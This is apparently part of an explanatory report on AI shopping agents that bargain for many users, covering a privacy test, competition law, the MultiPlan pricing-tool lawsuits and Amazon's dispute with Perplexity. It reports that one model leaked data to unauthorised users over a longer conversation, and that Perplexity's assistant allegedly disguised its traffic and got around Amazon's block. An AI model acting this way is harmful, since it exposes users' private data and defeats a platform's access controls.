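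Users can't judge fairness from their own receipts alone. Manchon reports that in December 2025, Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative asked 437 volunteers to buy the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. A dozen eggs at one store cost between $3.99 and $4.79, depending on the shopper. An operator that divides discounts among its users should therefore let an outside auditor compare what different users received, and should give each user a regular statement of what they gained and gave up.

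Joint planning also puts many people's budgets and preferences in one place, where the agent could leak them to other users. When Yang and colleagues tested whether models withheld information from people without permission to see it, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 out of 100 over ten rounds of conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but 60.4 for helping people who did have permission. An operator could reduce the risk of leaks by giving each user a separate copy of the agent that never sees anyone else's data. Each copy would send only what was needed, such as a ranking of restaurants, to an ordinary program that assigned tables by a fixed rule.

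## Does competition law allow a shared buying agent?

Ordinary shoppers can generally let one AI agent bargain for all of them. Competing businesses can often do the same if they openly buy as a group and don't make up too much of the market, but they break the law if they use the agent to fix what each will pay. Courts have yet to apply these rules to a shopping agent. In the closest case, doctors and hospitals accuse American health insurers of using a shared tool to hold down payments, and the first trials probably won't start before 2028.

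### Joint purchasing and buyer cartels

Suppose ten competing cleaning companies each need 1,000 vacuum cleaners. They could appoint one negotiator, tell the manufacturer that it speaks for all ten, and order 10,000 machines at $170 each. This is joint purchasing. If they instead negotiate separately after secretly agreeing that none of them will pay more than $170, they are a buyer cartel. The price is the same, but with joint purchasing the manufacturer knows it is bidding for an order of 10,000 machines, while with a cartel it thinks it is dealing with ten rivals and gets no larger order in return for the lower price.

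Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation (cooperation between competitors) classify a buyer cartel as a restriction "by object," which means an authority can punish it without proving that it did harm. A buying group is much less likely to fall into this category if it tells suppliers that it is negotiating for its members and that the terms will bind those members, and if it has a written agreement on how it works. It doesn't have to name the members.

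Authorities judge genuine joint purchasing by its effects. They are unlikely to object if the members' combined share is no more than 15% in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. A group with a larger share isn't automatically illegal, but authorities are likely to examine it more closely.

American law similarly distinguishes price fixing by buyers from joint purchasing. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements in restraint of trade, and in 1948 the Supreme Court let farmers use it to sue sugar refiners that had allegedly agreed on what to pay for beets. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal "per se," so a court doesn't ask whether the prices were reasonable. But in 1985 the Supreme Court declined to treat an office-supply cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, and noted that such cooperatives can help small retailers buy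 more cheaply. Courts usually judge joint purchasing under the "rule of reason," weighing its harm against its benefits.

Until 2023, federal agencies told health care providers that they would normally not challenge a purchasing group if its purchases made up less than 35% of all sales of the product and the products it bought jointly cost less than 20% of each competing member's revenue. The second condition was there because, if the ten cleaning companies bought nearly everything through one agent, they would have almost the same costs and might find it easier to charge their own customers the same price. The agencies have withdrawn this guidance, so the percentages are now only a rule of thumb.

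### Are ordinary shoppers covered?

Article 101, the EU's cartel rule, applies only to "undertakings," meaning those engaged in an economic activity. Someone who buys a vacuum cleaner for their own home isn't one. In the 2006 FENIN case, about Spanish public bodies that bought medical supplies for free health care, the EU's Court of Justice held that buying is an economic activity only if the buyer uses the goods for one. By the same logic, 10,000 private shoppers would not break Article 101 by agreeing to boycott a manufacturer until it cut its price.

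The operator is an undertaking whoever its users are, so the rules cover its contracts with manufacturers and stores, including price-parity clauses, and any deal with a rival operator on how much their agents will pay. The rules also cover users who buy for a business. Someone who rents out holiday apartments and buys the same vacuum cleaner for them is engaged in an economic activity, although one machine is far too small a purchase to interest a competition authority. An operator that plans to bargain for large companies should therefore find out which of its users are businesses and which of those compete with each other.

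The Sherman Act applies to "every person" who makes an illegal agreement, with no exemption for consumers. But private shoppers who pool their orders look more like a purchasing cooperative than a cartel, and they don't compete with each other to sell anything. An American court would probably apply the rule of reason and find little harm unless the agent controlled a large enough share of purchases to cause the harms of monopsony.

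### When users of one tool have agreed with each other

American courts can find a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy among companies that use the same tool, even if those companies never speak to each other. In such a conspiracy, one company (the hub) coordinates competitors (the spokes). There must be evidence that the competitors agreed with each other, not just that each had a contract with the hub, because each contract could be an ordinary purchase of software.

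Plaintiffs rarely have an email in which the competitors admit they agreed. They can instead point to parallel conduct, such as several companies adopting the same tool, together with "plus factors" that suggest an agreement. One common plus factor is behavior that would make sense for a company only if its rivals did the same. The printer ink boycott in the previous section is an example, because anyone who waits to buy while the others don't loses 98 cents.

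The EU's Court of Justice addressed a similar problem in its 2016 Eturas ruling. Lithuanian travel agencies used the same online booking system, whose operator sent them a message capping their discounts at 3%. The court held that a national court could presume that an agency that knew about the message had colluded, unless the agency objected, reported it or otherwise rebutted the presumption. Sending the message didn't by itself prove that an agency had read it.

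The travel agencies were sellers, but an operator that told competing businesses never to pay more than $170 would put those businesses in much the same position. The operator could be liable too. The European Commission fined a Swiss consulting firm, AC-Treuhand, for helping to organize cartels among makers of plastic additives, although the firm didn't make or sell any. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2015.

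### The MultiPlan lawsuits

MultiPlan, now called Claritev, calculates what insurers should pay doctors and hospitals that have no contract with them. Its tool, Data iSight, uses the cost of a service and the median payment for similar services. Providers allege that insurers used MultiPlan to fix these payments, and one federal judge in Illinois, Matthew Kennelly, is now hearing many of their lawsuits. The most important ruling so far is *In re MultiPlan Health Insurance Provider Litigation* (Kennelly, 2025).

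Insurers had shared a tool before. For about a decade, most of them estimated normal charges with Ingenix, a database owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. Providers thought its figures were too low, and patients had to pay the difference. After New York's attorney general investigated, UnitedHealth agreed in 2009 to close Ingenix, pay $50 million toward an independent replacement called FAIR Health, and use that replacement for at least five years. Other insurers reached similar settlements. When those obligations expired, the insurers began moving to MultiPlan, whose tool tends to produce lower payments than FAIR Health. The providers allege that over 700 insurers and other payers signed up, and that MultiPlan processed more than 80% of out-of-network payments in 2019.

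MultiPlan also negotiates for the insurers. The providers say that its offers are take-it-or-leave-it, and that a provider who accepts one must promise not to bill the patient for the rest. HFMA's *MultiPlan antitrust litigation gains momentum after rulings for providers* explains that MultiPlan's fee depends on the savings from the original bill. If a doctor bills $1,000 and accepts $400, the fee is based on the $600 difference, so a lower payment to the doctor raises MultiPlan's fee.

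The defendants asked Kennelly to dismiss the case, and he rejected their main arguments:

| Defense | Kennelly's answer |
|---|---|
| Insurers signed up at different times | Companies can join a conspiracy one after another |
| Each insurer can customize the tool | Agreeing to keep prices within a low range is also price fixing |
| The tool only recommends payments | Insurers allegedly adopt most recommendations with little or no change |
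| Providers can refuse and bill the patient | They allegedly accept more than 95% of first offers, since payment from a patient is less certain |
| Low payments save patients money | Savings can't justify price fixing |

On the last point, Kennelly quoted an earlier ruling: "Clearly mistaken is the occasional court that considers low buying prices pro-competitive." An operator accused of running a buyer cartel therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that it passed the whole discount on to customers.

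Kennelly rejected some of the providers' arguments. He found no sign that MultiPlan bought out-of-network care, so he didn't accept some providers' claim that it was a competing buyer, which would have made every contract with it an agreement between competitors. He also rejected the argument that insurers must have been conspiring because they paid for MultiPlan when cheaper tools existed, since nothing showed that those tools were as good.

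Kennelly was more persuaded by the argument about what the industry calls "abrasion." If one insurer pays less than its rivals, doctors may turn away its members, who then switch to another insurer. Low payments are much safer for an insurer if all the large insurers adopt them. The defendants replied that Cigna had started using MultiPlan in 2015, before many others, and that there was little evidence it had lost members. Kennelly thought this could be because doctors take time to notice low payments, and other large insurers had allegedly joined by around 2016. He also saw some merit in the claim that insurers were sharing sensitive information through MultiPlan.

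MLex's *MultiPlan, insurers fail to get out of US antitrust claims* (2025) reports that Judge Kennelly found a hub-and-spoke agreement plausible and let the case continue. He did not decide whether there was a conspiracy, because at this stage a judge has to take the plaintiffs' factual claims as true. MultiPlan and the insurers can still dispute all of those claims.

Another federal judge has been more skeptical. In a New York case described in BenefitsPRO's *The MultiPlan MDL* (2025), the judge ruled that an anesthesiology practice needed to show "something more" than lower payments, because making a practice less profitable isn't illegal in itself. The practice appealed.

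In the summer of 2026, Kennelly rejected another defense, that the providers' improper billing should limit what they can recover. HFMA reports that he also allowed some plaintiffs who had sued only MultiPlan to add 17 insurers as defendants. Lawyers are preparing 36 test cases for trials expected in early 2028. The providers want phone records that could show how often the insurers were in contact. The providers say their damages could exceed $100 billion, which antitrust law would triple. MultiPlan denies any conspiracy.

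The case is still growing. Romero (2026), in *New lawsuit accuses MultiPlan, insurers of out-of-network pricing "cartel"*, describes a complaint against MultiPlan and about two dozen insurers and plan administrators. The complaint alleges that the effects reached even insurers that never used MultiPlan.

### Three kinds of shopping agent

The answer for a shopping agent depends on what it does and who its users are:

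| What the agent does | Private shoppers | Competing businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Advises each user separately | Allowed | Allowed, unless other evidence points to an agreement |
| Uses data from all its users | No cartel problem in the EU and little risk in the US | Unsettled, and the MultiPlan case may clarify US law |
| Openly bargains for the group | Outside EU cartel rules and probably allowed in the US, unless the group is very large | Usually allowed for small groups |

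If an agent advises ten cleaning companies separately, they may all buy the same vacuum cleaner because it's the best one. This is parallel conduct, but each company would want good advice whatever the others did, so nothing suggests an agreement. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in favor of Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the software shared the hotels' confidential data.

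The second agent might learn from one company's purchase that the manufacturer will accept $165, then use this to negotiate for the next company. This is one of the main attractions of a shared agent for private shoppers, but when the buyers are competing businesses, one company's confidential prices influence what its rivals pay. The EU's 2023 guidelines warn that competitors can exchange sensitive information indirectly through a shared algorithm. In the US, the Justice Department told the court in the MultiPlan case that jointly using a pricing algorithm can count as acting together.

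An operator could lower the risk by keeping each business's recent deals separate. In November 2025, the rental software company RealPage accepted a similar limit in a proposed settlement with the Justice Department, which would let it train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old.

Even though the third agent sets out to lower prices for the whole group, it may be legally safer for competing businesses than the second, because everyone knows what the group is doing. The manufacturer can decide whether 10,000 orders are worth a discount, and the authorities can check how large the group is. MultiPlan, by contrast, allegedly negotiates one insurer's bill at a time and never offers a doctor more patients in return for a lower payment.

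Gal and her coauthor Raz Agranat doubt that the hub-and-spoke theory fits most shared agents. Users may choose the agent that gets the best terms without knowing that it combines their purchases, and punishing them would be unfair. The theory also fits poorly when an agent combines purchases of unrelated products, since flashlight buyers and tomato buyers aren't competitors.

### California's law on pricing algorithms

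California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, seems to cover some buyers' tools. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method, including software, that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an illegal agreement, and it forbids coercing someone into adopting the price or term that the algorithm recommends.

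This definition isn't limited to the prices that sellers charge. The law also counts pay for employees and contractors as a price, and a company pays that as a buyer of labor. The definition would therefore probably cover a tool that used the ten cleaning companies' data to recommend what each should pay for vacuum cleaners. The tool would be illegal only if there was also an unlawful agreement or coercion.

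Private shoppers fit the law less well, because two people who buy vacuum cleaners for their homes aren't competitors in the usual sense. Data on what they paid probably isn't competitor data, though the law doesn't define the term.

AB 325's ban on coercion could cause operators more trouble. Suppose an agent uses several competing businesses' data to calculate a price of $170, and its operator threatens to move 10,000 orders unless the manufacturer accepts. This is probably just hard bargaining, but the law doesn't define coercion. AB 325 also makes it easier to sue under California's antitrust law, because a complaint has to make a conspiracy plausible but doesn't have to allege facts that rule out independent action.

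### Small shares of many markets

Rules on dominant companies don't require an agreement, so they could apply to an agent's operator even if its users are all private shoppers. But the operator first has to be dominant in a particular market. American courts rarely find monopoly power below a market share of about 50%. EU authorities rarely find dominance below 40%, although they found British Airways to be a dominant buyer of travel agents' services with a share just under that.

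An agent could fall below these thresholds and still matter a great deal to a particular retailer. Suppose an agent handles 10% of purchases in every market where a general retailer sells. For every $100 of sales, the retailer pays $75 for goods and $22 for rent, wages and other fixed costs, which leaves a profit of $3. If the agent takes its 10% elsewhere, the retailer has sales of $90, pays $67.50 for goods and still owes the $22. Its profit falls to 50 cents, so it might give in to the agent's demands even though no court would call the agent dominant.

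Agranat and Gal give the example of an agent that represents 25% of the buyers at Target, which is well below the usual threshold for dominance. They add that even a dominant agent wouldn't necessarily break the law. In the US, a monopolist breaks the law only if it also excludes competitors, for instance by making stores refuse other agents. EU law also bans unfair purchase prices, but authorities use that rule only in extreme cases. Some countries go further. German law, for example, can protect a supplier that has no reasonable alternative to a particular customer, even if that customer isn't dominant.

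Agranat and Gal also report an objection from the economist Joseph Harrington. If an agent's share of purchases grows because it serves people well, condemning that growth would punish the operator for good service. Agranat and Gal reply that the law could forbid combining purchases and leave the rest of the service alone, but they worry that regulators couldn't separate the two in the agent's code. Regulators might then have to choose between allowing the combination and banning the agents.

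This choice may be less stark than they fear when the bargaining is open. Someone at the operator has to decide to offer a manufacturer 10,000 orders at once, and a regulator could forbid such offers without touching the code that recommends vacuum cleaners. The leverage an agent gets simply because its users follow similar advice would be much harder to separate from the recommendations. Harrington's objection is strongest there, because a rule against that leverage would in effect forbid giving many people the same good recommendation.

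### Can a store keep an agent out?

Even a lawful purchasing group gets no discount from a store that won't accept its agent. In the US, a company acting alone can usually choose whom it deals with, with some exceptions for monopolists. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is about which laws a store can use to enforce that choice when a customer has chosen to use the agent.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising the assistant's visits as ordinary Google Chrome traffic. It also wrote that within 24 hours of Amazon blocking Comet in August, Perplexity released a version that evaded the block. Amazon sued days later under federal and California anti-hacking laws. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity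 replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival AI product that threatened its advertising business.

In March 2026 a district judge sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's store and destroy the data they had collected. The order never took full effect, because the appeals court suspended it and then threw it out on August 4. The conclusion that the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers rests partly on how the assistant works. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity and gets instructions back, but Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's.

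The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminally liable for helping an agent access the store. They gave little weight to Amazon's argument that the assistant might not find customers the best price, partly because those customers had chosen to use it.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling is narrow. It concerns agents that run on the shopper's own machine, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. An agent that opens the store's pages from its operator's servers could get a different result. The court also left open whether a company with more control over its agent might itself be gaining access. In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

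Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless," according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10.

Amazon then turned to its terms of service. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed a new version of its complaint on September 21, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse, after Meta refused its request to remove Amazon's store from Muse. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse can't see people's passwords.

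The contract claims are still pending. Even if Amazon loses them, it can try to block agents by technical means, as it has done with Muse. Agreeing with other large retailers to shut out the same agent would be much riskier legally, because American law can treat such an agreement as an illegal group boycott.
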